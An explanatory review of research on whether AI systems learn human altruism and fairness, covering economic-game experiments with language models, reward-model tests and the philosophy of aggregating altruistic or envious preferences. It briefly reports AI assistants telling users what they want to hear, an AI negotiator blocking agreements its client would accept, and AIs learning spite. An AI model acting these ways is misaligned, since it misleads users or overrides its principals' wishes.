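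Both methods also depend on prior assumptions about which rewards are plausible. When Villin and Dimitrakakis weakened these assumptions until nearly every reward was equally plausible, the estimates of the agents' own rewards became no better than guesses. Both methods also performed poorly with agents who were very erratic or almost perfectly predictable.

The researchers then simulated a kitchen with three chefs, two of whom worked at a time. One chef liked cooking, another liked delivering, and the third liked both. All had a λ between −0.25 and zero, so they were selfish or slightly spiteful. After inferring the chefs' own rewards, the researchers replaced one chef with an AI and set its λ to values from −8 to 8. With data from all three pairs, the AI affected its partner's results almost exactly as an AI that knew the true rewards would have. The error was 0.025, compared with 0.330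 for the same method with one pair and 0.450 for an existing method.

With the existing method, raising the AI's λ didn't help its partner and sometimes hurt her. To see how this can happen, suppose Eve gets 0.2 from cooking a soup and has a λ of −0.25. Blocking her partner's delivery lowers his reward by 1, which is worth 0.25 to her. A model that wrongly treats Eve as an egoist can fit her choices equally well by setting her own reward for standing at the delivery counter to 0.25.

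An AI now replaces Eve's partner, with λ set to 4 to make it kind. It can bring Eve a tomato to cook, or withhold the tomato so that she goes to the counter. Using the mistaken estimates, it values bringing the tomato at 0.8 and withholding it at 1, so it withholds the tomato and Eve loses the 0.2 she would have got from cooking. A higher λ widens the gap between the two estimates, so the AI makes the wrong choice more reliably.

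### No term for inequality

Villin and Dimitrakakis's formula has no term for inequality between agents. The inequality-averse chooser with an alpha of 0.8 and a beta of 0.6 acts as if her λ were 1.5 with a poorer partner and about −0.44 with a richer one. No single λ fits both, so the change of partners that should reveal her altruism would produce contradictory evidence.

A modeller could use the contradiction by estimating separate weights for richer and poorer partners. With a single λ, the agent's dislike of inequality may end up elsewhere in the model. For instance, if the state of the game includes both players' scores, the model can treat a small gap between them as something the agent enjoys for herself, which would make her view about fairness part of her self-interest.

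### How far the learned motives generalize

In both studies, a learned reward guided behaviour in situations outside the training data. In the simulated kitchen, an AI that only copied the chefs did worse than every method that inferred rewards, with an error of 0.548 in its partner's results. But the new situations were fairly close to the old ones. Oliveira and colleagues changed the floor plan, while Villin and Dimitrakakis changed the altruism weight in the same kitchen. Only the donation task involved a different activity, and the researchers supplied its connection to the original task.

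Neither study compared an AI's predictions for a new situation with what people did in it. Oliveira and colleagues suggest having Latino and White participants play the donation game, and say that a mismatch would mean the AI had learned the wrong values. A mismatch wouldn't be surprising, given how weakly laboratory games predict everyday kindness. Oliveira and colleagues also cite Cronk (2007), in which Maasai men played the same trust game differently when the experimenter described it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition.

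Rajesh Rao, the senior researcher on the cooking study, told the University of Washington that he expects the approach to scale with more data, and more varied data, from each culture. Variety probably matters more than amount. A future study could have people cook with several partners, some with better kitchens than theirs and some with worse, and then play the donation game themselves. If the rewards the AI learned from each person's cooking predicted that person's donations better than their group's average did, that would be good evidence that the AI had learned a motive that applies across situations.

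## Do language models and reward models pick up human altruism and fairness?

The researchers in the cooking study knew exactly which behaviour their AI had learned from, but the source of a chatbot's generosity is much harder to identify because any stage of its training could affect how it divides money. Companies first train a language model to predict huge amounts of text (pretraining). They then train it to follow instructions and to give answers that people rate highly, often with the help of a reward model.

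Researchers usually study this by describing a game to a language model and recording its answer. The model has nothing to gain or lose, so its answer is closer to a stated preference than a revealed one.

How a model shares is also separate from how well it predicts what people will share. Someone who has read Engel's meta-analysis could predict that dictators will give 28 percent on average and still give half herself. A reward model only scores answers that another model has written, so it neither shares nor predicts.

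### Predicting how people share

In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2026) tested whether GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024 and has since superseded, chooses as people do. They gave it six of Charness and Rabin's two-option dictator games. In one, the dictator could take 600 and leave the other player 400 ("Left"), or take 300 and leave 700 ("Right"). GPT-4o played each game 1,000 times, with no instructions beyond the game itself.

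People were fairly evenly divided in most of these games, but GPT-4o strongly favoured "Right" in nearly all of them. The share of its answers for each option differed from people's by 42 percentage points on average. In the example above, "Right" is the generous option, but a model that tends to pick the second of two options would also choose it. Unless the order varied, the answers don't clearly show generosity.

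Manning and Horton then tried to improve GPT-4o's predictions of people's choices by assigning it preferences. They set up three agents, each with a level from 1 to 10 for self-interest, concern for the total payoff and inequality aversion. A search program tried 20 sets of levels and kept the set that best matched people's choices. For comparison, they repeated the search with three irrelevant traits: fondness for the sitcom *New Girl*, passion for taxidermy and ability to swim.

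The table shows the average error in percentage points. In the two-stage games, the first player either picks a division or lets the second player choose between two other divisions.

| Games | GPT-4o alone | With the three motives | With irrelevant traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six dictator games used in the search | 42 | 20 | No better than GPT-4o alone |
| Twenty two-stage games, first player | 52 | 17 | About the same as GPT-4o alone |
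| Twenty two-stage games, second player | 29 | 15 | Slightly better than GPT-4o alone |
| Eight new three-player games | 25.9 | 20.6 | 26.4 |

The irrelevant traits hardly helped, so the benefit of the motives wasn't just due to extra wording. The motives also helped in games that the search hadn't used, which is a fairly demanding test. Manning and Horton point out that a model told to offer between six and nine dollars could match people perfectly in a 20-dollar dictator game, but the instruction would make no sense in a five-dollar game.

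The gain was smallest in the three-player games, which the researchers invented and tested on 494 new participants. Charness and Rabin's games may have been in GPT-4o's pretraining data, but these can't have been. Everyone chose the same option in one of the eight games, and people were fairly evenly divided in the rest. If choices in those seven were within 16 percentage points of an even split on average, always predicting 50 percent would have done as well as the agents with motives.

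The best levels are also an odd description of human motives. One agent had the maximum level of both self-interest and inequality aversion, another had low levels of everything, and the third was almost purely selfish. Together, the three agents roughly reproduced how often people chose each option. But the levels are instructions to GPT-4o, and a level of 10 doesn't correspond to any particular *w* or beta.

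### Matching people's judgements of fairness

*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared people and models more directly. It used the answers of 150 people who had each judged ten divisions of treasure, and asked seven language models the same questions in the same order.

One question asks the participant whether her share is acceptable when she is one of four pirates dividing ten items. The items are worth 236 dollars to her in total, and she gets a trophy and a jacket worth 73 dollars. Her share is proportional, because it is worth more than 59 dollars, a quarter of the total. If another pirate gets a stone bust, a diamond and a radio worth 101 dollars to her, her share isn't envy-free, because she would rather have his. It still meets a weaker standard, envy-freeness up to one item, because without the diamond his bundle would be worth only 63 dollars to her, less than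 her own.

The seven models gave the same answer as the matching person between 55 and 67 percent of the time, and the more capable models did no better than the others. Phi-4, a small Microsoft model from 2024, did best. GPT-5.6-Terra, a 2026 model and the newest of the seven, gave the same answer 61 percent of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, two reasoning models from 2025, did slightly worse. Newer generations of these last three models have since been released.

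No model could have matched everyone, because people disagreed. If 70 percent of people accept a share, a model that always accepts it matches 70 percent of them, and no fixed answer does better. Models matched people most often on very small and very large shares, where people also agreed most with one another.

Han and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning Phi-4 and Gemma 3, a Google model from 2025, on the participants' answers would help. Phi-4 improved on questions about whether a share was acceptable, but mainly because it gave the most common answer whether or not the division was fair. Gemma 3's accuracy on questions about swapping bundles fell by more than 40 percent.

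Han and colleagues blame the small dataset, and don't take the result as evidence against fine-tuning in general. The failure resembles the one in pooled preference models, where the fitted score is higher for one answer even though people are divided. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2026) mentions Centaur, which Binz and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned on large-scale data about human behaviour across many tasks. A larger dataset would help with rare situations, but a model trained to give one best answer could still miss the disagreement between people.

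### What models give away

In *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve working paper, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) tested the models' own behavior. They used ten models that anyone can download, released between 2024 and mid-2025, several of which now have successors. In the game, if the receiver refused the offer, the first player kept everything, so the offer carried no risk for the first player.

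The researchers described the game in three ways: the model advised "Player A", played as Player A, or played directly against the user. The table gives approximate offers as a share of the pot, calculated from the published regressions for prompts that didn't ask for reasons.

| Model | Advising Player A | Playing as Player A | Playing against the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
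| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 2% | 20% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 45% | 46% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 44% | 16% |
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 54% | 51% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 45% | 54% |

When they played, most models tended towards an even split, but Gemma 3 gave nothing and Maverick gave little. The size of the pot made almost no difference. For some models, the choice depended greatly on whether they were playing or advising. Llama 4 Scout gave away nearly half of the money when it played but advised others to keep almost all of it.

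### Are the models more averse to inequality than people?

Cook and colleagues measured the models' dislike of inequality by fitting Fehr and Schmidt's formula with a softmax choice rule. They couldn't fit it to Gemma 3, which always gave the same answer. For eight of the other nine models, the estimated dislike of being ahead was between about 1.5 and 3.7. (They call this parameter alpha, but it is usually called beta.) They compare these estimates with a human figure of about 0.42.

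A beta above 1 is strange because it implies that someone would throw away her own money just to be less far ahead, even if nobody else got it. The game never let the models throw money away, so the data don't show that they would.

The estimates are also not uniquely identified. When the sum is fixed, the formula's predictions for offers below half depend only on (2β − 1)/T, and those for offers above half depend only on (1 + 2α)/T, where T is the temperature. The data can therefore determine only two numbers, but the formula has three unknowns. OLMo 2's published estimates are roughly β = 3.7, α = 1.1 and T = 0.37, but β = 2.1, α = 0.3 and T = 0.19 predict the same offers.

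Despite this problem, all eight models still seem more averse to being ahead than the average person. If alpha can't be negative, the temperature can't be arbitrarily low, and beta must then be about 0.7 or more for every model. We can't tell how much more averse they are than people, and the data provide very little information about how averse they are to being behind.

### When the game looks like something else

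Cook and colleagues then disguised the game. In one version, a currency trader can offer a buyer a discount, and if the buyer refuses, the trader sells at the full market price. The arithmetic is the same as in the original game, but the models' offers fell sharply towards zero, and both Llama 4 models offered nothing.

The researchers found signs that the disguise worked partly because the models stopped drawing on academic studies of bargaining games. In the undisguised game, Phi 4's explanation for offering 40 percent was that offers of 40 to 50 percent "are commonly accepted". That is true of the ultimatum game but irrelevant here, where a refusal leaves the first player with everything. Gemma 3's explanation for a tiny offer, that the other player would probably prefer something to nothing, also wrongly assumed that the first player needed the offer to be accepted. A model's explanation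 may not describe what produced its answer, but these two suggest that some offers were responses to a different game.

The currency version doesn't show that the models' fairness is more superficial than people's. A person who would share a windfall with a stranger probably wouldn't offer a bank a discount, because no norm requires it. Cook and colleagues didn't test people on the currency version, so it is unclear whether the models reacted more strongly to the wording than people would.

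Giving the models a persona had less effect. The researchers told them to answer as one of 60 fictional Americans, with details such as age, job and city. The persona explained about two thirds of the variation in Gemma 3's offers but no more than about 6 percent in any other model's. Mistral Small 3.1, playing an accountant, still offered 45 percent and justified the offer in accounting terms.

### Changing generosity from the inside

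Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, looked for the internal activity behind a model's offers in a dictator game. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small 2024 model that Meta has since superseded. It gave away 46.4 percent of the money on average, 49.1 percent when the prompt described it as generous and 22.1 percent when the prompt described it as selfish.

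They used a tool called a sparse autoencoder, which breaks the mixed activity inside a model into separate features that are easier to interpret. The search worked like this:

1. They compared the features' activity under the generous and selfish prompts and kept the 2,048 that differed most.
2. They sorted some of these into features that were more active in quick, associative tasks and features that were more active in multi-step reasoning.
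3. They kept the generous prompt but gave selected features the activity they had under the selfish prompt.

Changing the reasoning features reduced giving by 10.3 percentage points, compared with 1.0 point for the associative features and 0.6 for a similar number of the unsorted features. The reverse change under the selfish prompt increased giving. This is good evidence that the features affect the model's answers, because the prompt stayed the same.

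The researchers also combined the differences into a single adjustment they could apply without mentioning generosity. In a trust game, this adjustment raised the share the model invested from 16.4 to 43.2 percent, and the opposite adjustment lowered it to 2.8 percent. The model's answers to three numerical reasoning puzzles hardly changed, so the adjustment wasn't just raising or lowering every number.

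It is less clear that the features represent altruism. Zhang and colleagues found them by comparing instructions to be generous with instructions to be selfish, so they may partly represent how the model plays a character. The effect on other games suggests a more general pattern, though the unadjusted model gave nearly half in the dictator game but invested only a sixth in the trust game. The experiment also can't show which stage of training produced the features.

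### Models with a share of their own

The models looked less generous in the pirate questions. In one version, participants could see how the others valued each bundle and could swap with another pirate. People accepted fewer than half of the available swaps that would have benefited both sides, while every model accepted more than 80 percent. But a substantial share of people also made swaps that left them worse off and the other pirate better off, which most models never did.

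Phi-4 was tested in both this experiment and the Federal Reserve one. It offered around half of the money in the dictator game but made significantly more selfish swaps than people did. Both results would be hard to explain if the model put a fixed weight on other people's payoffs.

The models also had stricter standards for an acceptable share. They accepted envy-free shares more often than people did. People accepted shares that met only the weaker standards about half the time, whereas most models accepted them far less often, and the most advanced ones almost never did. Han and colleagues warn that an AI negotiator with such standards could block agreements that its client would have accepted. Strictness about one's own share isn't altruism either, since it can mean demanding more for oneself.

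### Models that divide work among others

In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested 20 language models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model assigned a long series of questions and maths problems to 12 smaller language models of varying ability, and received no share itself. The researchers treated each task as a job opportunity for the model that received it.

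The efficiency score measures correct answers relative to cost, with longer answers costing more. The fairness score is one minus the Gini coefficient (a standard measure of inequality) of the number of tasks each recipient got. If five of the 12 recipients shared all the tasks equally, the fairness score would be 5/12, or about 0.42. The combined score is fairness multiplied by efficiency.

| Who assigned the tasks | Fairness | Efficiency | Combined score |
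|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (best of the 20 models) | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.525 | 48.20 | 24.20 |
| GPT-5-High (lowest of the 20 models) | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| Rule: whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| Rule: one of the best performers so far | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |

All 20 models allocated tasks more efficiently and less equally than random choice. Shi and colleagues conclude that most have a strong utilitarian tendency, but a utilitarian allocator who cared only about output should have done far better. The most efficient model scored 69.46, little more than half the simple performance rule's score. GPT-5-High distributed tasks about as unequally as if five recipients had shared them all, with little gain in output.

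Some of the inequality may therefore come from poor judgement about who works efficiently. The models saw only the three most recent turns of the history, which probably made efficiency harder to judge.

The models' priorities were also easy to change. The models divided tasks less equally when the researchers limited answer length. Threats and temptations in the prompt made them divide tasks more equally but reduced their output somewhat.

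### Why models look egalitarian in one task and utilitarian in another

The contrast exists partly because dividing equally reduces output in the task benchmark but not in the dictator game, where the total is the same however the model divides it. A model that put output first and used equality to break ties would split ten dollars equally in the game and still give most of the work to the best workers in the benchmark.

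The two situations also have different norms. An even split is the obvious answer when nobody has earned the money, but few people think a manager should give an accounting job to whoever has had the fewest jobs. Most of the spectators in the experiments on merit would probably have rewarded the better performers too. Shi and colleagues didn't ask people to make the same allocations, so their results don't show whether the models were more utilitarian than people.

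A model can apply a different standard of fairness depending on what it is asked. Han and colleagues examined the written reasoning of three models and used another AI to label the main reason for each answer. When a model was shown only its own bundle and asked whether it was acceptable, the main reason was usually whether the bundle held at least a quarter of the total. When a model was asked whether to swap, the main reason was usually its own gain, unless the division was already envy-free.

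The Federal Reserve study and the task benchmark used entirely different models. A cleaner test would give the same model both kinds of task and vary how much output is lost by dividing equally. If the model stopped dividing equally once the loss was large, a single utility function that trades off equality against output could describe the contrast. If it divided money equally and work unequally whatever the loss, the wording or the norm would be a better explanation.

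### What reward models score highly

A chatbot's generosity could come partly from a reward model's preferences. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) tested 27 reward models and similar systems on safety, morality, ethics and social bias in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*. They turned existing datasets into pairs of answers and recorded which answer each model scored higher.

The five models examined in detail are all from 2024. RewardBench is a standard test of general quality. The other columns show how often each model preferred the answer the dataset labels as better.

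| Reward model | RewardBench score | Safety | Moral norms | Ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-70B | 95.0 | 88.3% | 89.8% | 70.3% |
| Skywork-8B | 92.8 | 92.2% | 91.3% | 71.8% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 90.5 | 84.8% | 89.8% | 73.8% |
| InternLM2-7B | 87.6 | 87.9% | 88.0% | 75.1% |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 83.2 | 84.0% | 95.1% | 72.1% |

The model with the highest quality score did not come first in any of the three areas, and the model with the lowest did best on moral norms. In the moral-norms test, the models chose between two actions without being shown the relevant norm, so they had evidently learned a lot about what people consider decent.

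The ethics scores need more careful interpretation because they depend on the prompt's wording. On one set of questions, INF-ORM-70B identified the more pleasant of two situations only about 42 percent of the time, worse than guessing. When the researchers changed the prompt to ask explicitly for a pleasant situation, it was right 69 percent of the time. From the first result alone, a modeller might have concluded that the reward model did not reflect any concern for welfare.

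A nearly neutral average can also combine opposite tendencies. Skywork-8B preferred a stereotypical sentence to an anti-stereotypical one in about 64 percent of pairs about gender but only 43 percent of pairs about race. Its overall rate was about 51 percent.

Across the 24 models with a published RewardBench score, the score had a correlation of 0.80 with average accuracy on safety, morality and ethics, but almost none (−0.09) with the size of a model's gender bias on another test. Higher-scoring models avoided racial and religious stereotypes more often, though this seems to reflect the family of language models they came from. Ghazaryan and Dönmez conclude that developers have to test social behaviour separately.

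None of these tests involves dividing money. The closest are the ethics questions about justice, where the five models preferred the reasonable statement 84 to 91 percent of the time. This doesn't show that the models give weight to other people's payoffs, because a reward model could be good at recognizing unreasonable claims and still score generous and selfish divisions equally.

Researchers could test this with the methods economists use on people. They could write pairs of answers that are identical except for how they divide the money, then vary the price of giving and who is richer. Keeping the wording the same matters because generous answers are often warmer too, and the reward model might be scoring the warmth rather than the generosity.

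### Where a model's generosity comes from

A language model that gives away half of its money may have learned generosity from the descriptions of people sharing in its pretraining text. It may instead be drawing on articles about dictator games, advice on manners and stories with a moral, which the text also includes. Phi 4's remark about commonly accepted offers sounds more like recalled information than concern for the other player.

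A model's apparent generosity could instead come from training on people's ratings, which may teach it what looks generous. Cook and colleagues cite Sharma and colleagues, who found that five AI assistants often told users what they wanted to hear, and that people and preference models sometimes preferred such answers to correct ones. When a model plays directly against the user, the user receives the money, so a large offer may just be another way to please them.

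That can't be the whole explanation, because training a model to be helpful evidently doesn't guarantee that it will share. Mistral Small 3.1 offered 44 percent to an imaginary Player B but only 16 percent to the user, and Gemma 3, also a chat model, offered the user nothing.

Instructions are another source of differences in generosity, and the easiest to change. Llama-3.1 gave less than half as much when one word in the prompt made it selfish. Companies often give their chatbots instructions that users don't see, so two products built on the same model could differ in generosity just because of those instructions.

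Developers can also deliberately train a motive into a model. Lu and colleagues found that GPT-4o cooperated too readily in economic games and responded too little to payoffs. They fine-tuned two versions of it on choices calculated from utility functions. One function counted only the player's own payoff. The other also included a Kantian concern for what would happen if everyone acted the same way. This concern favours cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma where each player earns three dollars if both cooperate and one dollar if both defect.

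The effects of this small artificial dataset went beyond the games. Both versions gave answers that favored self-driving cars that save the largest number of people. But the self-interested version's answers showed less willingness to buy such a car when its own family would be at risk, while the Kantian version's answers showed no change. The two versions also set different prices as sellers in a simulated market. When the prompt encouraged competition, the self-interested version charged the price that standard theory predicts, and the Kantian version charged significantly less.

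Neither version learned these patterns from human choices, because the fine-tuning data contained none. The original GPT-4o had already learned from human text, and probably needed that training to apply a rule from simple games to cars and prices. Still, an observer who saw only the Kantian version's steady behaviour could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model had learned it from principled people.

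Researchers would have to test a model after each stage of training to find out where its generosity comes from. OLMo 2 would be a good candidate because its developers published its training code, samples of its data and copies of the model saved during training. It offered about half of the money in every role that Cook and colleagues gave it. If it already did so after pretraining, people's ratings couldn't be the original source. If it did so only after training on people's ratings, researchers could remove the comparisons that involve sharing, retrain it and see whether the generosity disappeared.

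## Should a preference model encode altruism, fairness, both or neither?

A model meant to predict people's behavior must represent every motive that affects it, even ugly ones such as envy. Suppose two workers earn the same wage and their employer gives one of them a raise. The other loses nothing, but she may resent earning less than her colleague and work less hard or quit. A model that left out envy would fail to predict this.

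When a system makes decisions for several people, however, its designers have to decide which motives should influence those decisions. They can give it an accurate model of the second worker's envy without letting that envy count against the first worker's raise. The choice matters most when the system adds up people's utilities, which is the usual way to combine them. If those utilities include altruism or inequality aversion, the same dollar or the same gap can be counted more than once.

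### Counting the same interest twice

Suppose a system divides ten dollars between Nadia and Omar. Nadia gets *x* and Omar gets *y*. Each values their own share at its square root, so every extra dollar matters a little less than the one before. Omar is selfish, but Nadia gives his welfare as much weight as her own:

Nadia's utility = √x + √y

Omar's utility = √y

Total = √x + 2√y

The total counts Omar's welfare twice, once because he cares about it and once because Nadia does. An extra dollar adds about 1/(2√x) to the total if Nadia gets it and 1/√y if Omar does. These amounts are equal when *y* is four times *x*, so the system gives Nadia two dollars and Omar eight. If it counted only each person's own interests, the total would be √x + √y and each would get five dollars.

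Nadia doesn't want the unequal division either. Her utility is 4.24 when she gets two dollars and reaches its maximum of 4.47 when each person gets five. Her utility already balances both people's interests fairly, so when the system adds Omar's, the result shifts in his favor.

The table shows what happens if Nadia cares about Omar more or less.

| Nadia's weight on Omar's welfare | Nadia gets | Omar gets |
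|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.00 | $8.00 |
| 0.5 | $3.08 | $6.92 |
| 0 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| −0.5 (spite) | $8.00 | $2.00 |

So Nadia gets less money if she is kind to Omar and more if she is spiteful. If Omar cared about her as much as she cared about him, they would get five dollars each, whatever the weight. Double counting distorts the division only when people differ in how much others care about them. In a larger group, it would favour people with many friends over people with none.

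People on AI alignment forums have argued about whether this is a flaw. Critics say it punishes altruists and gives everyone a reason to hide or suppress their kindness. Defenders reply that a group trying to satisfy its members should give less to an altruist, since she already gets some satisfaction from what the others receive. But Nadia would be more satisfied with an even split. As another participant pointed out, an altruist can do better by her own standards when the system ignores her altruism.

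That depends on what Nadia wants for other people. She wants Omar to have what he wants for himself. If she instead wanted him to give up smoking and he didn't want to, ignoring her altruism would remove her wish from the decision.

The forum debate also raised a circularity problem. If two people care only about each other's utility, their utilities must be equal but could be any number. One proposal is to let altruism apply only to what others want for themselves, not to their altruism. This removes the circularity but not the penalty, because Nadia's formula already works this way and she still ends up with two dollars.

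### Counting the same gap twice

Now suppose two people have five dollars each, and the system can give one of them four more at no cost to the other. Both have Fehr and Schmidt's utility function, with an alpha of 0.8 for being behind and a beta of 0.3 for being ahead. The gift changes their utilities as follows:

- The person with nine dollars gets 9 − 0.3 × 4 = 7.8.
- The person with five dollars gets 5 − 0.8 × 4 = 1.8.

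The total falls from 10 to 9.6, so the system does not make the gift. If one person already had nine dollars, it would destroy four of those dollars to bring the total back up to 10.

Each dollar of the gap lowers one person's utility by 0.3 and the other's by 0.8. The total loss of 1.1 is more than the dollar is worth to the person who gets it. Whenever these two weights, alpha and beta, add up to more than one, a system using this formula blocks any gain to one person that opens a gap and takes no money from the other.

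Most of the lost utility comes from envy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a definition of envy as distress at other people's well-being "even though it does not detract from one's own", which fits the person who still has five dollars. Without her envy, the total would be 12.8 and the system would make the gift. But envy alone wouldn't block the gift, because the total would be 10.8 if the person with nine dollars didn't mind being ahead.

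The numbers in this example are higher than typical estimates. In Nunnari and Pozzi's meta-analysis, alpha and beta add up to 0.77 across all experiments and 0.94 in strategic games. A system using those averages would allow the gain but value each dollar of it at only 23 or 6 cents, respectively.

### Keep every preference

The simplest policy is to count everything people want, whatever the reason. Its defenders can point out that if a system ignores some preferences, somebody has to choose which ones, and that person's values then override everyone else's.

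Ignoring altruism can also lead a system to choose an outcome that everyone affected likes less than another available one. Suppose it divides ten dollars between a mother and her son, and each person's welfare is the square root of the money they get. The mother gives her son's welfare twice the weight of her own, and he is selfish. If the system counts only their own interests, each gets five dollars. The mother would rather keep two and let him have eight, which raises her utility from 6.71 to 7.07, and he would also rather have eight.

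The economist John Harsanyi gave this idea a formal basis in 1955. He showed that if a group's decisions are consistent under uncertainty and respect whatever everyone agrees on, they maximize some weighted sum of the members' utilities. Russell's slides for *Provably Beneficial AI* (2019) add the condition that people must agree about how likely different futures are. The theorem doesn't specify the weights. It also takes each person's utility as given, so it doesn't determine whether the system should first remove anything from those utilities.

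Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, is probably the best-known advocate of building AI around human preferences. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he proposes that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences as far as possible, and that it should start out uncertain about what they are and learn about them from human behaviour. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) counts commands, requests, inaction and even social structures as behaviour.

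Critics ask what such a machine would do if most people wanted something wrong, such as factory farming. According to *Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?*, a reader's summary of Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell answers that following people's preferences is still better than letting one programmer impose his ideals on everyone. He adds that the machine's behaviour would improve as people's views did.

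This answer is less convincing when people want to harm someone. Suppose a hundred people would each gain one unit of utility from watching a man be humiliated, and he would lose 50. Total utility would rise by 50, so a system that counts every preference equally would humiliate him. With a large enough audience, it would do so even if each person enjoyed it only slightly.

### Remove envy and spite

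In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behavior* (1977), Harsanyi argued that utilitarians should exclude preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment and malice. In his view, we count other people's preferences because we have goodwill towards them, and goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help him hurt another.

The political philosopher Robert Goodin called this kind of filtering "laundering preferences" in a 1986 essay. One argument for filtering is that people have preferences about their own preferences. An envious man may wish he weren't envious, and he may not want a public decision to depend on his envy.

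Russell takes a similar view in *Human Compatible*. He models what Alice wants using her own well-being, *a*, and Bob's, *b*:

Alice's utility = a + Cb − E(b − a) + P(a − b)

*C* measures how much she cares about Bob, *E* her envy and *P* her pride. Collecting terms gives (1 + *E* + *P*)*a* + (*C* − *E* − *P*)*b*. Envy and pride therefore reduce the weight she puts on Bob's well-being, just as malice would.

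Envy and pride also increase the weight on Alice's own well-being, which makes envy profitable. Suppose Alice doesn't care about Bob, her envy and pride add up to 0.5, and Bob is selfish. If well-being is again the square root of money, a system that adds their utilities will give Alice nine of the ten dollars. Without her envy and pride, she would get five.

In his slides, Russell recommends that machines "zero out" sadism, pride and envy. He is more cautious in his essays, where he lists evil preferences and positional goods among the open research problems. A positional good, such as the best seat in a theatre or the top job in a company, is valuable partly because other people don't have it. Zeroing out envy and pride would remove much of the value people place on such goods, and some people would object.

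This policy allows the harmless four-dollar gain, but it doesn't fix the double counting of altruism, so Nadia still gets only two dollars. The modeller must also measure envy separately, and may not be able to do so from choices. Suppose one woman has a *C* of 0.5, with envy and pride adding up to 0.25, and another has a *C* of 0.2 and no envy or pride. Both put one fifth as much weight on Bob's well-being as on their own, so they rank every outcome the same way. Laundering raises the first woman's weight on Bob to one half but leaves the second's at one fifth.

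Some complaints that look like envy are about fairness. If two people do the same work and one gets nine dollars while the other gets five, the second has a reasonable complaint even though the first person's extra four dollars cost her nothing. Her choices may imply the same alpha as those of someone who resents a neighbour's lottery win, and a filter that removes alpha would discard both objections.

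Envy and spite can also protect people from exploitation. In the ultimatum game, someone with an alpha of 0.8 refuses three dollars out of ten but accepts four. If an agent negotiates for her using her preferences without the envy, it accepts any positive offer, and a selfish proposer who knows this will offer one cent.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent large-scale suffering, suggests in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* that AI systems might learn spite from human preferences, and that developers could filter out feedback that encourages it. The Center acknowledges that less spiteful systems might be easier to exploit, but doesn't currently think this outweighs the benefits.

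### Count only people's own interests

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin wanted to exclude kind preferences about other people as well as hostile ones. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), he distinguished personal preferences, about what one gets, from external preferences, about what other people get. He imagined a community choosing between a swimming pool and a theatre. Some people who never swim support the pool because they admire athletes. If their support counts, the swimmers' interests get extra weight just because other people think well of them, and the theatregoers lose out.

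By 1988 Harsanyi had come to agree that utilitarians should exclude all external preferences, even friendly ones. Otherwise, a person with many well-wishers would count for more than a person with few.

Economists reached a similar conclusion about public projects. Governments sometimes survey people about what a project is worth to them, and the answers can include pleasure at other people's benefits. In *Is Sympathy an Economic Value?* (1993), Paul Milgrom argued against counting this sympathy. Theodore Bergstrom analysed the problem in *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society* (2006).

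For example, a park might cost Ann and Ben 50 dollars each and give each of them 40 dollars' worth of enjoyment. Each gives the other's welfare half the weight of their own. In a survey, Ann values the park at 60 dollars: 40 for her own enjoyment and 20 for Ben's. Ben does the same, so the total is 120 dollars and the park wrongly seems worth its cost of 100 dollars.

But each of them pays 50 dollars for 40 dollars' worth of enjoyment. Ann loses 10 dollars herself and feels Ben's loss of 10 as another 5, so she is 15 dollars worse off, and Ben is too. The survey counted their sympathy for each other's enjoyment but not for each other's costs. Comparing the total cost of 100 dollars with their private benefits of 80 dollars would have given the right answer.

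The result changes if Ann cares about Ben spending time in the park, perhaps because she thinks he needs fresh air, and not about his welfare in general. Then his costs don't bother her. If he feels the same way about her, each gains 40 + 20 − 50 = 10 dollars, and they should build the park. So whether a system should count altruism in such a case depends on what the altruist cares about, which her choice alone may not show.

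If the model contains only people's own interests, the designers can still put fairness into the rule that combines them. For example, a rule that adds up the square roots of people's shares gives more weight to gains for the poorer person. The table compares this rule with two others when each person starts with five dollars.

| Division | Total dollars | Sum of square roots | Sum of Fehr-Schmidt utilities |
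|---|---|---|---|
| Five and five | 10 | 4.47 | 10 |
| Nine and five | 14 | 5.24 | 9.6 |
| Nine and two | 11 | 4.41 | 3.3 |

The square-root rule allows a change that gives one person four dollars and takes nothing from the other, but blocks it if the other loses three dollars. Adding the dollars allows both changes, and adding the Fehr-Schmidt utilities blocks both. Designers could choose the rule using votes, the judgements of impartial spectators, or choices made behind a veil of ignorance.

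The mother could object that this policy overrides what she wants. A partial reply is that she can act on her altruism afterwards. If each person gets five dollars, she can give her son three of hers to reach the division she likes best. Nadia would keep all five of hers, since she prefers an even split. Both women end up with the division they prefer, and the system doesn't need any information about their altruism.

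That works for money but not for a hospital bed or a school place, which people usually can't pass on. It also doesn't work for things that matter to people but don't affect their own lives. If many people want a deep-sea species to survive but none of them will ever see or benefit from it, a system that counts only their own interests will give its survival no value.

Personal and external preferences aren't always easy to separate. Dworkin recognized that one can depend on the other, as when someone wants colleagues of his own race because he looks down on other races. A father's wish for his daughter to be happy is about someone else, but it's also a large part of what he wants from his own life.

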